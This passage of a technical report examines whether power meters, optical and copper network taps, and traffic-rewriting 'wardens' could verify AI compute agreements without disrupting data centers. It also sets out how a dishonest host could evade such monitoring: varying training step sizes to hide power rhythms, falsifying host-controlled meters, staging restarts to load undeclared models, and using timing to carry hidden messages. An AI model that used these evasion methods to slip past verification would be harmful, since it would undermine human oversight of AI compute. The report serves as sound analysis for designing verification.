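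Evidence on power meters is thinner. The closest case is an outage at Microsoft's Azure on April 1, 2025, during power maintenance, though the work is not known to have involved a meter. Technicians noticed smoke from a UPS on one power feed, and customers were affected within a minute. According to the timeline that Graphisoft, an Azure customer, reposted, technicians restored power in 15 minutes, but one database service did not recover until more than two and a half hours after the first smoke. If a verifier's meter needed similar work on a feed, the host would have to plan for software recovery time as well as the loss of power.

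### What operators report

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys their operators, publishes the most widely used figures on outages. The latest edition, *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), found that power problems caused 45% of operators' most recent significant outages, down from 54% a year earlier. The share caused by fire suppression systems rose by six percentage points, but only 96 operators answered this question, so six points is about six answers. The 45% figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the drop from 54% could be chance.

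A second survey covered all interruptions to computing services, including those that began outside the data center. Of its 403 respondents, 23% named networks as the most common cause over the past three years and 21% named power. Taps, wardens and power filters would sit in the two systems named most often, but the survey doesn't measure how many interruptions they would add.

Human error is a larger concern for installation. Of 199 survey respondents, 59% listed staff failing to follow procedures among the main ways human error had contributed to outages, and installation mistakes were also a common answer. In 2025, a procedural error during cooling maintenance at a CyrusOne data center led to a major outage that disrupted trading for 11 hours at CME, which operates large financial markets. Under an agreement, technicians would be fitting unfamiliar devices under new rules, possibly with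 foreign inspectors present, so such mistakes seem more likely than usual.

These surveys have other limits. The answers are anonymous and can depend on the respondent's job. Donnellan and colleagues do not yet cover the large AI training sites, whose failures they call "not yet well understood". Their categories do not include monitoring equipment, so an outage that began with a faulty meter would probably count as a power failure.

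Operators also count monitoring and analytics among their most effective investments in reliability. The telemetry that caused OpenAI's outage was meant to improve reliability too. A verifier's devices would give the host this benefit only if the host could also see the readings. Sharing them might be an easy way to make hosts more willing to accept the devices.

### Which failures could happen to hardware

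OpenAI's telemetry ran on every node, and CrowdStrike's sensor ran on millions of computers, so one fault could appear almost everywhere at once. Monitoring devices that share firmware carry the same risk. Passive splitters avoid this risk because they have no firmware, and a failed current transformer affects only the circuit it is installed on.

Fast rollouts made the software failures much worse. OpenAI's rollout reached all its clusters in 29 minutes. Technicians need much longer to fit thousands of meters, so a host would probably see the first ones fail before the last ones were installed. Slow installation doesn't protect against hidden faults like CrowdStrike's missing input, which can remain unnoticed in every device until a new setting, or even a date, triggers them. Keeping the devices offline would rule out a bad remote update, but a technician would then have to visit each device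 to fix a bug.

Being unable to make repairs could be a worse problem with hardware. OpenAI's engineers knew what to remove but couldn't reach it, and the staff in Frankfurt had to wait outside a sealed hall. If a monitoring device is sealed, the host's technicians may be able to reach the fault but still need the verifier's permission to touch it.

A warden failure could also cut off the host's engineers from remote access. In Cankaya's design, a pod's frontend link may also carry the commands that engineers use to manage its servers, so if the warden on that link failed, the host could lose both the pod and remote access to it. The usual remedy is a separate management connection, like the emergency route that OpenAI promised to build. But a host could use that connection to smuggle data out of the pod, so the verifier would want a warden on it too.

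## Can power use be measured without interrupting the power?

A verifier can measure the alternating current in a live cable with a sensor that clamps around it, so the power can stay on. Measuring power also requires a voltage reading, which needs a wire connected to the live conductor, and an electrician has to open the panel to install either the sensor or the wire. A clamp-on sensor is unlikely to disturb the servers once it is in place, but the installation might, and so might any meter that the servers' current flows through.

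### How the sensors work

Current in a conductor creates a magnetic field around it, and clamp-on sensors measure that field. A current transformer is an iron ring with a coil of thin wire wound on it. Alternating current in the conductor makes the field in the ring rise and fall, which drives a small, proportional current through the coil. A ring rated 2,000 to 5, for example, delivers 5 A to the meter when the conductor carries 2,000 A. An electrician must disconnect the conductor to slide it through a solid ring. A split-core ring opens and closes around a connected conductor, but it is somewhat less accurate because dirt or a poor fit between the halves weakens the field in the iron.

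A Rogowski coil is a flexible loop of wire with no iron inside. Its output depends on how fast the current changes, so its electronics add up those changes to calculate the current. The loop can bend around thick bars that a rigid ring wouldn't fit. *Metering Current Transformers*, a page from the reseller ZotSupply, lists a 24-inch coil for about $160 with a claimed accuracy of 1% between 50 and 5,000 A.

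Current transformers and Rogowski coils need a changing magnetic field, so they can't measure a steady direct current, but Hall-effect sensors can. In a Hall-effect sensor, the magnetic field pushes the charges in a strip of semiconductor to one side, which creates a small voltage across the strip. The reading tends to drift with temperature. A fluxgate sensor repeatedly magnetizes a small core to its limit in both directions, and an outside field makes the two directions unequal. It is usually more accurate than a Hall-effect sensor and more expensive.

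Shunts and inline meters are part of the circuit they measure. A shunt is a short metal bar with a precisely known resistance, so the current can be calculated from the voltage across it. Falcone (2025) explains in *Introduction to Transformer Rated Metering*, a training deck for utilities, that inline meters are typical of homes and that pulling one out of its socket cuts off the customer's power. Transformer-rated meters are not part of the circuit and read a scaled-down copy of the current. Power companies use these meters to bill large customers, so accurate metering doesn't require an inline device.

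### What "revenue-grade" requires

Revenue-grade equipment is accurate enough for billing. GSA's *Low-Cost Submetering* (2025), from the agency that manages US federal buildings, gives an error of 0.5% for revenue-grade current transformers, citing the American metering code ANSI C12.1-2022, and 2% for standard ones. Under the international standard, IEC 61869-2, a class 0.5 current transformer may be off by 0.5% at its full rated current and by 1.5% at a twentieth of it. This affects data centers in which two feeds share the load, because each feed normally carries no more than half of its equipment's capacity.

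The meter attached to the ring adds its own error, commonly up to 0.2% or 0.5%. If the ring and the meter are both off by 0.5% in the same direction, the total error is about 1%. Larger errors come from bad records. Reese (2022), in *NREA Field Meter Testing*, warns that a meter can pass its test while the current or voltage transformers feeding it are wrong, and that a mismatch between recorded and installed equipment can cause a major billing error. If the records list a 2,000-to-5 ring but an electrician installed a 1,000-to-5 one, the meter reports twice the true current.

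The table compares the sensors for a site that draws 100 megawatts (MW). The figures for Hall-effect and fluxgate sensors are typical values, and those for the shunt come from the catalogue of Accuenergy, a meter maker. None of the figures include errors from the voltage measurement or the meter.

| Sensor | Measures direct current? | Must the circuit be off to fit it? | Typical error | Error on 100 MW |
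|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-core current transformer | No | Yes | 0.5% | 0.5 MW |
| Split-core current transformer | No | Not always | 0.5–2% | 0.5–2 MW |
| Rogowski coil | No | Not always | 1% | 1 MW |
| Hall-effect clamp | Yes | Not always | 1% or more | 1 MW or more |
| Fluxgate sensor | Yes | Usually | 0.1% or less | 0.1 MW or less |
| Shunt | Yes | Yes | 0.1–0.5% | 0.1–0.5 MW |

### Where a clamp-on meter still makes contact

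Power is voltage multiplied by current, averaged over time. A verifier with only a current sensor has to assume the voltage, and if the true voltage is 2% lower than assumed, the power reading is 2% too high. The meters GSA evaluated therefore connect a wire, called a voltage tap, to the live conductors. One type uses a single tap for up to 42 circuits in the same panel, so a verifier could meter many racks with few live connections. Each tap needs its own fuse, so that a short circuit in the meter's wiring doesn't trip the breaker that supplies the servers.

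Unplugging the meter from a current transformer is dangerous while the conductor is carrying current. With the meter attached, the current in the coil almost cancels the magnetizing effect of the current in the conductor. Without that cancellation, the field in the iron swings sharply and can produce thousands of volts across the open coil, enough to injure a technician or start a fire.

A utility technician prevents a dangerous voltage by closing a switch that short-circuits the coil before removing the meter. Some rings contain a resistor that keeps their output low, and Accuenergy lists split-core models with an output of 0.333 volts. A Rogowski coil has no iron and doesn't present this hazard. Either type would suit a verifier better, because visiting technicians could replace a faulty meter without shutting off the circuit or risking a dangerous voltage.

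### What an inline meter adds

An inline meter requires one shutdown to fit and another to remove, unless the installer adds a bypass. The meter adds at least two joints to each conductor, or at least six across the three live conductors of a three-phase supply.

A poor electrical joint heats up, giving off power equal to the current squared times its resistance. A joint of 1 milliohm carrying 1,000 A gives off 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000 watts, roughly the output of a small room heater, from a piece of metal that fits in a hand. A sound bolted joint might have a hundredth of that resistance and give off 10 watts. The poor joint lowers the voltage by only 1 volt, which is hard to notice on a 415-volt supply, and it barely changes the current, so the breaker doesn't trip. Operators usually look for such faults with thermal cameras, but a sealed meter could hide the joint from the camera.

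Duplicated feeds make the fault harder to find. If two feeds each carry 500 A, a 1-milliohm joint on one gives off 250 watts. If the other feed fails, the current through the joint doubles and the heat rises to 1,000 watts, so the joint would be most likely to fail when the servers have no other supply.

Modern AI halls carry large currents. AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* gives 150 to 400 kilowatts (kW) per rack, supplied at 415 volts AC or 380 volts DC. At 415 volts three-phase, that is about 210 to 560 A in each live conductor. A pod of racks drawing 1 MW would need about 1,400 A, so a joint that carries 1,000 A is ordinary in these halls.

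### Fitting meters in a working hall

A four-wire, three-phase circuit needs three current sensors. If each rack has two feeds, that makes at least six sensors per rack, or more than 1,300 for the roughly 220 racks that hold 16,000 chips. If one sensor failed, no chips would stop, but an electrician has to work inside hundreds of panels to fit them all.

The safest method is to switch off the circuit, lock its breaker open, and test that the conductors are dead before touching them. US workplace-safety rules generally require this unless switching off is infeasible or would create a greater danger. A host that only wanted to keep a training run going would have trouble qualifying for either exception. The rules exist partly because of arc flash, an explosive discharge through the air that a dropped tool or a slipped probe can set off. It can severely burn anyone nearby, and the fault trips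 the breaker upstream, which may supply many more racks than the panel under repair. The rules call for protective clothing, barriers and specially trained staff when work is done on live equipment.

*PUE Baselining Methods and Resources*, a federal slide deck on measuring data center efficiency, suggests that hosts avoid working on live equipment by waiting for a maintenance window or, if the equipment is duplicated, shutting down one system at a time. The wait may be longer than expected, because pausing a training job for maintenance doesn't switch off the panels. In a hall with two feeds, the racks run on one while electricians work on the other, which leaves the racks without a backup feed. AMD recommends UPS protection only for core systems such as switches, storage and control servers, so a brief fault on the remaining feed could cut power to the AI chips.

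The chance of such a fault during the work is small. If a feed fails once every two years on average and the installation needs 80 hours on a single feed, the chance of a failure during those hours is about 0.5%. Mistakes seem a greater danger, such as a technician switching off the wrong breaker. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, operators often blamed outages on staff who failed to follow procedures.

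Wrong protection settings are a less visible mistake. Suppose each of two feeds carries 800 A, and after the work a technician leaves one breaker set to trip at 1,200 A. The breaker holds for months. When the other feed goes down, this one has to carry 1,600 A and trips too. Changing sensors can have the same effect, because some breakers measure current through a current transformer. If an electrician replaces a 2,000-to-5 ring with a 1,000-to-5 one, the breaker reads twice the true current and trips at half the intended load. A verifier can avoid this by using its own rings and not touching the ones that serve the breakers.

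After installation, installers should check each reading against a known load. A ring fitted backwards gives a negative reading, and a meter that combines the current from one phase with the voltage from another can be badly wrong. If nobody notices the error until the panels are closed, electricians have to open them again.

### Fast swings in training load

An ordinary billing meter may be accurate but too slow to detect training. Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results, so in synchronous training, power use rises and falls across the whole hall at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that in published models of training, the draw falls by about 30% roughly once a second. On a 100 MW training load, that is a swing of about 30 MW, or 30 times a 1% metering error.

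Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter at the site's electrical input, even as the rhythm speeds up and slows down. On simulated five-minute recordings, it found at least 96% of training runs when the host made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a main training run. This required at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. With one-second averaging, the detection rate fell to 32%. The program compares each frequency with the others in the same recording, so a constant calibration error would largely cancel out. A fast clamp-on meter with a 2% error might therefore do better than a slow revenue-grade one.

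Varying the amount of work in each step was the most effective way to hide the rhythm, and it escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of simulated runs. In a small training experiment, this method took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

All the power data was simulated, and the program searched only for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Each step in Meta's 100,000-chip runs takes about 20 seconds, or 0.05 cycles per second, which is below that range, although power may swing faster within each step. A verifier could search for slower rhythms but would need longer stretches of data. Power use is sometimes also periodic when chips answer user requests, so an honest host could have to explain a false alarm.

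Instruments on the grid might make installation at the data center unnecessary. Utilities already use phasor measurement units to track voltage and current at key points. These devices are good at detecting slow swings from large data centers, according to a Department of Energy summary, but they miss faster ones because they filter the signal. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) recommends supplementing them with devices that record the electrical waveform in detail, which produces large volumes of data. The verifier would also have to trust a utility that may be under the host government's control.

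A sensor beside the chip can capture much more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a Rogowski probe to the power supply of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program trained only on recordings of declared work (answering requests and idling) detected all 188 bursts of hidden training in a day of test recordings, after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The probe didn't measure voltage, so this kind of check can work without a voltage tap.

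Monitoring a whole hall this way could create a lot of work for the host. If each of 16,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 1,800 an hour. The 8.8-hour figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. The verifier could also ignore alarms that affect only a few chips. It would, however, need to record every kind of declared work in advance. When Kimpson left out the recordings of idle time, the program was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

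Baker and colleagues expect that precisely measuring the power use of individual chips may require redesigning servers to fit a device between each chip and its power supply. These devices would be inline rather than clamp-on, and a data center would need thousands of them.

### Busways and direct-current racks

Where busways supply the racks, their metal casing keeps sensors away from the individual bars. The verifier could fit sensors where the supply enters the busway, or inside the tap-off boxes that connect it to each rack. A sensor at the entry covers many racks, but to install it, the electrician has to work on the supply to all of them. Replacing a tap-off box with a metered one interrupts only one rack's feed. The bars sit close together, so a loosely placed Rogowski coil can pick up some of the field from neighboring bars.

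Ordinary current transformers cannot measure direct current because its steady magnetic field induces no current in the coil. Direct current can also magnetize the iron core so strongly that the transformer misreads alternating current. Rogowski coils cannot measure steady current either. Kimpson's probe could detect fluctuations in the chip's supply current but not its steady level, which was enough to recognize training but not to measure energy use.

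Racks often convert alternating current to direct current at about 48 volts, which a metal bar then distributes to the servers. A 400 kW rack needs about 8,300 A at 48 volts but only 500 A at 800 volts. NVIDIA has announced an 800-volt direct-current design for racks from 2027. A shunt that produces a typical 50 millivolts at full load would give off about 25 watts of heat at 500 A and 415 watts at 8,300 A.

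Higher-voltage direct current is also more dangerous to interrupt. Alternating current drops to zero a hundred or more times a second, which helps an arc go out, but direct current doesn't, so an arc can burn for longer. An electrician would have to shut down an 800-volt rack before fitting a shunt to it, and the meter would need insulation between its data connection and the 800-volt circuit.

A verifier can avoid most of this by metering the alternating current before it reaches the converters. The reading then includes conversion losses of a few percent, and any batteries or capacitors in the racks will smooth out the power swings that reveal training. For a host that installs storage to flatten its load, Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between the storage and the chips, or metering the storage itself. If the storage is inside the rack, the meter has to go there,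 which brings back the difficulties with direct current. Hall-effect clamps are probably the least disruptive choice in that case, if the verifier can accept their lower accuracy.

### What a 1% error could hide

On a site that draws 100 MW, a 1% measurement error is 1 MW. AMD describes racks that hold 72 of its chips. At 150 to 400 kW per rack, each chip accounts for about 2.1 to 5.6 kW, including its share of the rack's other equipment. One megawatt would supply roughly 180 to 480 of these AMD chips, or about 800 older NVIDIA H100s, whose eight-chip servers draw around 10 kW. The LLM360 K2 project trained its model on 480 chips, so a 1% error could hide enough power for a training run, though a much smaller one than the 16,000-chip run that produced Llama 3.

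Better accuracy helps less than this suggests, because the amount of energy used doesn't show how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes a perfect meter and calculates how much computing a dishonest host could still hide. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored, all of which the host controls. The host can do the declared work with little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work, because the verifier has to allow for the possibility that the declared work used more.

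The main term of the formula is h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden. Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation, and r_hidden is the energy use per hidden operation. If declared work fills half the machine and uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, and hidden work uses 1 unit, the host can hide computing equal to 25% of the machine's capacity. A second term accounts for uncertainty about the power used for anything other than computing. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

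Based on measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips, the upper limit on hidden work was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The limit can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. An actual schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% in the most favorable case for the verifier, which included rerunning the declared work under the same operating conditions.

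A 1% metering error would add roughly one or two percentage points to these limits, depending on how much energy the hidden work needs. That is negligible when the limit is 41% but substantial when it is 5.9%. Higher accuracy is therefore most useful to a verifier that already has much deeper access to the host's work. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect that recognizing workloads from power use would be difficult against a determined state, but easier with temporary access to the state's code.

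Inline metering does not seem worth the risk on alternating current. Revenue-grade clamp-on equipment already has a total error of 1% or less near its rated current. If an inline meter halved that error, the verifier's measurement of a 100 MW site would improve by half a megawatt, the power used by about 90 to 240 new chips. But the host would have to shut down power to install each meter and add new joints to every conductor. Stopping 16,000 chips for an hour costs about $85,000 at the price used earlier. Inline shunts make more sense on direct current, where clamp-on sensors are less accurate, but only if the manufacturer builds them into the rack before delivery.

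### Relying on the host's meters

The least disruptive option is to use the host's existing meters. AMD recommends power strips that monitor each rack, and the chips report their own power draw. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation gives an error of about 5% for the chips' readings, which would be 5 MW on a 100 MW load. Reading these meters requires no electrical work, but the host controls them and could change the numbers.

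Independent checks can limit this. Baker and colleagues say a few standard electricity meters might be enough to measure a whole data center's power use. If the verifier owned those meters, it could compare their total with the sum of the host's rack readings and the power used for cooling. They also suggest checking whether the cooling equipment and heat output match the reported power, and inspecting the site for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Inspectors could read the meters' logs on site with the host present, as nuclear inspectors do. The host could open a random sample of meters to look for hidden functions.

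Checking the total can still miss small lies, because the meters have errors and cooling power varies with the weather. Suppose a site has 400 racks drawing 250 kW each, and the host conceals the power used by four of them. The missing power is 1 MW, or 1% of the total, which a 1% measurement error could hide. If inspectors compare the host's readings with readings from their own sensors on 60 randomly chosen racks, they have about a 48% chance of including at least one of the four. After three such rounds, the chance is about 86%.

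These spot checks would require the electrical work again each time if inspectors had to open a panel. Instead, electricians could fit low-voltage current sensors and fused voltage connections during one maintenance window and run their wires to a socket outside the panel. Inspectors could later plug in a meter without exposing any live parts. Installing the same socket in a new hall before its power comes on would avoid both the arc-flash risk and the hours on a single feed. Much of the computing capacity an agreement would cover may not exist yet, so this could spare many hosts a retrofit.

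## Do network taps slow or break the links they watch?

A passive tap adds almost no delay but takes some of the link's light, so links with little light to spare are likely to fail more often. An active tap can stop all the traffic passing through it, so its reliability matters more than its speed. The evidence comes mostly from calculations and from faults in ordinary AI networks, because there seems to be no public data on how reliably the few prototype verification taps run.

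### What a splitter takes

Optical links end in transceivers, plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. To fit a passive tap, a technician cuts the fiber between two transceivers and joins the ends to the splitter, which has a second output for the verifier's monitor. The splitter has no electronics to slow the signal. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to travel through a meter of fiber, so a few extra meters add very little delay.

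Engineers measure lost light in decibels (dB). A 3 dB loss leaves about half the light, and a 10 dB loss leaves a tenth. Losses along a link add up. A splitter that leaves a fraction f of the light on the live link loses −10 log₁₀(f) dB, which is 3.01 dB for a 50/50 splitter, 0.46 dB for 90/10 and 0.22 dB for 95/5. Cankaya allows up to 0.2 dB more for imperfections in the splitter, called excess loss, and 0.05 dB for each of two splices, which are joints made by melting the fiber ends together. The totals are then up to 3.31, 0.76 and 0.52 dB.

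The receiving transceiver makes more errors as the light gets weaker. It can correct a limited number of them, so a link may look healthy until it is close to its limit and then start losing data.

### How much light a 400G link can spare

400G-DR4 is a common type of link that carries 400 gigabits per second over 500 meters of single-mode fiber, whose core is so narrow that light has only one path through it. The Ethernet standard, IEEE 802.3, allows this link to lose about 3 dB between its transceivers. Cankaya gives a stricter limit of 2.7 dB for links whose connectors reflect more light. The fiber loses 0.4 dB per kilometer, so it loses only 0.2 dB over 500 meters.

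Connectors cause more loss than the fiber, typically 0.35 dB for each connection between two plugs. A direct cable has two connections and loses 0.9 dB in total, including the loss in the fiber. NVIDIA's reference design runs each link through two patch panels, where technicians join cables, so each link has four connections and loses 1.6 dB. The table shows how much of the 2.7 dB budget is left after adding a tap.

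| Splitter | Loss from the tap | Left over, direct cable | Left over, patch panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.8 dB | 1.1 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.52 dB | 1.3 dB | 0.6 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.76 dB | 1.0 dB | 0.3 dB |
| 50/50 | 3.31 dB | −1.5 dB | −2.2 dB |

A 50/50 splitter alone exceeds the budget. Cankaya concludes that 90/10 and 95/5 splitters are feasible on single-mode links with either kind of cabling, but the calculations only partly support this. He rates a tapped link feasible if at least 1.5 dB is left over, marginal if 0.5 to 1.5 dB is left, and infeasible below that. No tapped link in the table reaches 1.5 dB, and the 90/10 splitter with patch panels falls below 0.5 dB. With a 3 dB budget, only the 95/5 splitter on a direct cable would be feasible. All four combinations would be feasible only with a budget of about 3.9 dB, so he may have counted marginal links as feasible or assumed a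 different transceiver.

His conclusions also leave out the extra connectors that links between pods may need. Two more would add 0.7 dB of loss, and a link with patch panels would then exceed the 2.7 dB limit with either splitter. A verifier that wants to remove splitters for laboratory checks would probably prefer plugs to splices, but plugging a splitter into an existing connection turns one connection into two. That adds 0.35 dB, compared with 0.1 dB for splices, and would leave a link with patch panels and a 90/10 splitter only about 0.1 dB below the limit.

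A link that exceeds the budget may still work, because the standard assumes the weakest transmitter and least sensitive receiver it permits, and most pairs do better than that. But the host would be relying on the quality of individual parts, and a large cluster has thousands of them.

### Half a decibel across thousands of links

Cankaya defines taps as devices that copy traffic "without disrupting normal operation", but warns that even 0.5 dB of extra loss would measurably increase the failure rate across a fleet of links. These claims are compatible if all but a few links have light to spare.

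Cankaya bases the warning on *Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters*, by John, He and colleagues, which describes how Meta tracks its transceivers from introduction to retirement. According to Cankaya, the paper shows the lowest light level that modules of one common type received over a day. The first percentile of these daily lows was −3.42 dBm, or about 0.45 milliwatts, and a few modules received less than −8 dBm, about 0.16 milliwatts. (dBm is a decibel scale on which zero is one milliwatt.) Lasers also dim with age, so a link that has enough light when technicians fit the tap may not have enough a few years later.

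The paper is about monitoring rather than taps, so the higher failure rate is an inference from the spread of light levels. The inference seems sound, but Cankaya's remedy may be too weak. He recommends 95/5 splitters to avoid the loss of about 0.5 dB from a 90/10 splitter, but that figure counts only the diverted light. With splices and excess loss included, a 95/5 splitter also loses about 0.5 dB.

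For example, a job on 16,000 chips might have about 16,000 links at one level of its network. If 0.5% of them had less than 0.5 dB to spare, fitting 95/5 splitters would push about 80 links past their limits. The host could find most of these in advance, because transceivers report how much light they receive, and could clean the connectors or replace the weak modules first. The installation would take longer, but fewer unexpected link problems would occur during a training run.

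The host wants the splitter to take as little light as possible, but the verifier needs enough to read the signal. A 90/10 splitter sends the monitor −10 to −7 dBm, and a 95/5 splitter sends it −13 to −10 dBm. A good receiver with an ordinary light sensor needs about −9.7 dBm at the signal speed of today's 400G links. With a 95/5 splitter, the verifier would therefore need a more sensitive detector, like those manufacturers already build into long-distance transceivers.

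Faster links make this harder. When the signal rate doubles, the best ordinary receiver Cankaya found needs −4.8 dBm, about three times as much light, so the verifier would have to amplify the diverted light or take a larger share. The host should prefer amplification, since an amplifier on the monitor's branch can fail without affecting the live link.

### Links that are harder to split

Multimode fiber has a core about 50 micrometers across, wider than that of single-mode fiber, and light takes many paths through it. The paths differ in length, so pulses spread out as they travel. Operators use multimode fiber for short links because its transceivers are cheaper.

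Multimode links have a smaller budget, typically about 1.9 dB. With 50 meters of fiber and two connections, a link has about 1 dB to spare. A 95/5 splitter reduces that to about 0.5 dB, and a 90/10 splitter to 0.3 dB. With four connections, only 0.35 dB is left even without a tap. These figures are consistent with Cankaya's conclusion that a splitter is feasible only at 95/5 and only with direct cables. Even then, the verifier would struggle to read the diverted light, because there is no suitable amplifier for the wavelength multimode links use. Cankaya expects the industry to move to single-mode fiber, but the change is incomplete. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (2026) describes a production network with several million transceivers on both kinds of fiber.

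Links in Google's AI clusters send light in both directions through one fiber at the same wavelength. Devices called circulators separate the two directions at each end. According to *ACOS* (2026), this design halves the cost of optical switching. A tap would need its own circulators, which lose a lot of light, and Google's optical switches already cause much of the loss the links can tolerate. A verifier could ask Google to install ordinary transceivers instead, but that would give up the saving. It could also leave these links untapped, but a Google pod can contain more than 9,000 chips, enough to train a frontier model without sending any traffic to another pod.

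Optical splitters don't work on copper links, so a copper tap has to receive the electrical signal, reconstruct it, and send it on. A retimer, a chip already used to clean up signals on long copper connections, could do this. Today's retimers each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and Cankaya expects the delay to be longer at the next signal speed. A switch manufacturer could instead add a monitoring output to the switch chip, which would not delay the working link. Both options depend on manufacturers' cooperation, and he expects at least a year of preparation before production could begin.

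The retimer's delay matters only if the chips exchange many small messages. Suppose 64 chips in a rack add up their gradients by passing data around a ring, which takes 2 × (64 − 1) = 126 rounds. Each message crosses two cables, one to the switch and one from it, so two retimers together delay it by 120 nanoseconds. Over 126 rounds, that adds about 15 microseconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) note in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that such exchanges finish in milliseconds. The retimers would add 0.3% to a 5-millisecond exchange, and the whole run would slow by less because the exchange is only part of each training step.

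Inference could slow down more. When a model is spread over many chips, producing each token (a word or part of a word) can take hundreds of small exchanges. For small messages, software can use a method that needs only six rounds for 64 chips, so the retimers add about 0.7 microseconds per exchange. With 200 exchanges per token, the delay is about 0.14 milliseconds, or 1.4% of the 10 milliseconds a fast service takes per token. A host that competes on speed would notice that, but it would probably worry more about failures, because a large rack can contain thousands of copper cables, and each retimer needs power and sits in the path of the data.

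### Active taps at the facility's edge

Active taps are much easier to accept at the edge of the data center. Users already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token, so they won't notice a device that holds a packet for a few microseconds. The verifier may even want to add delay, because uneven timing can carry hidden messages.

The edge also carries little traffic for the size of the site. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 chips answering text requests sends less than 1 gigabit per second to the outside, which a cheap 10-gigabit network card could easily handle. For 200,000 chips, the total is about 600 gigabits per second. Even with 100 times as much traffic, he estimates the materials for the taps would cost $885,000.

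Cankaya's concern at the edge is reliability. In his example, a 256-chip pod produces 50 billion tokens a day, which sell for $2 per million, so a failed tap on the pod's only outside link puts $100,000 a day at risk, or about $4,200 an hour. That estimate is a little high, since elsewhere in the same research note he calculates that a similar pod produces 385,000 tokens per second, or about 33 billion a day, which would earn $67,000. The loss would be smaller still if other pods had spare capacity to take over the requests.

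The number of pods behind each tap matters more than the exact price of a token. A site with 200,000 chips has about 780 such pods. If each pod earned $100,000 a day serving users, the failure of one device carrying all their traffic could cost about $3.3 million an hour. A complete second set of taps, at $885,000, would pay for itself by preventing one 16-minute outage.

Cankaya expects reliability to be manageable, since network equipment more complicated than a tap already works well. Existing taps for financial trading support this view for devices that only copy traffic. A warden also rewrites traffic, so it can fail in additional ways. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) overwrites header fields, such as a connection's starting sequence number, with random values.

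The device has to store how it changed the sequence numbers of every open connection. If it restarts and loses that record, the connections break and users have to reconnect, possibly all at once. The device also needs random values. The host and the verifier each supply a random number generator, and the device combines their outputs so that neither party can choose the result. If one generator failed and the stock of prepared numbers ran out, the device presumably couldn't open new connections.

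A tap's timing can also cause data loss. Ethernet sends data in units called frames. If a tap releases data at fixed intervals without checking where frames begin and end, it may cut a frame in two, and the receiver will discard the pieces. The tap therefore needs logic to recognize frames, and designers have already built such logic into fast reprogrammable chips.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest spreading the work over many devices, perhaps one per pod, mainly because one device would need too much memory to track every connection. This would also limit the damage from each failure, though failures would be more frequent. If 780 devices each had a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours, one would fail about every five days, but users of the affected pod could move to others. One such device serving the whole site would fail only about every 11 years, but it would cut off every pod at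 once. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months. Showing that hundreds of them can run for years would take much longer.

### Storage taps can slow a restart

Taps on the storage network could slow a training run without any device failing. The links would have passive splitters, but to save money, they would share the processors that hash the traffic. Storage links usually carry little traffic, with short bursts when a job loads or saves a model. Cankaya suggests buying enough processors for about 12% of the links' combined capacity, roughly twice the average load. The host would then have to avoid filling all its storage links at once, which he calls a minor constraint.

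The slowdown may not be minor for a large synchronous job, because all the pods save their checkpoints at the same time. Cankaya responds that chips can copy a checkpoint to nearby memory first and move it to storage gradually over the next 100 steps. That should work well for saving, but after an interruption every pod needs the latest checkpoint before training can continue.

Suppose loading a checkpoint at full speed takes 30 seconds. If the host may use only 12% of the links' capacity, loading takes about 250 seconds, which lengthens a nine-minute restart to almost 13 minutes. With an interruption every three hours, the run would lose nearly 2% of its productive time, far more than the 0.1% lost to occasional failures of 10,000 reliable devices in the earlier example. The actual loss could be much lower, because few jobs fill every storage link when they load, and some systems copy the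 model from healthy chips instead of from storage.

A host and verifier could avoid the problem by agreeing on exceptions for restarts, but the taps would miss some traffic during restarts, and a dishonest host could stage one to load an undeclared model. Buying more processors would be simpler. Cankaya estimates that the processors cost $15,000 to $30,000 per pod, for a pod that costs about $12 million. Enough processors to cover the full capacity would cost about eight times as much, or 1% to 2% of the pod's price. Sharing processors among several pods could reduce the cost, unless all those pods belong to the same job.

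### Fitting taps to a working network

To install a splitter, the host first moves traffic off the link. A technician unplugs or cuts the fiber, splices in the splitter, cleans and inspects the connectors, and tests the link before it carries traffic again. A single-mode core is only about 9 micrometers wide, so a speck of dust on a connector can block much of the light.

Monitoring a 400G-DR4 link in both directions takes eight splitters and 16 splices, because the link sends its data over eight fibers, four in each direction. Cankaya counts one splitter per link and lists the division of traffic among several fibers as an open question. A pod with 256 such links would need about 4,100 splices, or more than 340 hours of work at five minutes each, although some machines can splice several fibers at once. Cable makers could also build the splitters into new cables, so technicians would only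 have to swap cables.

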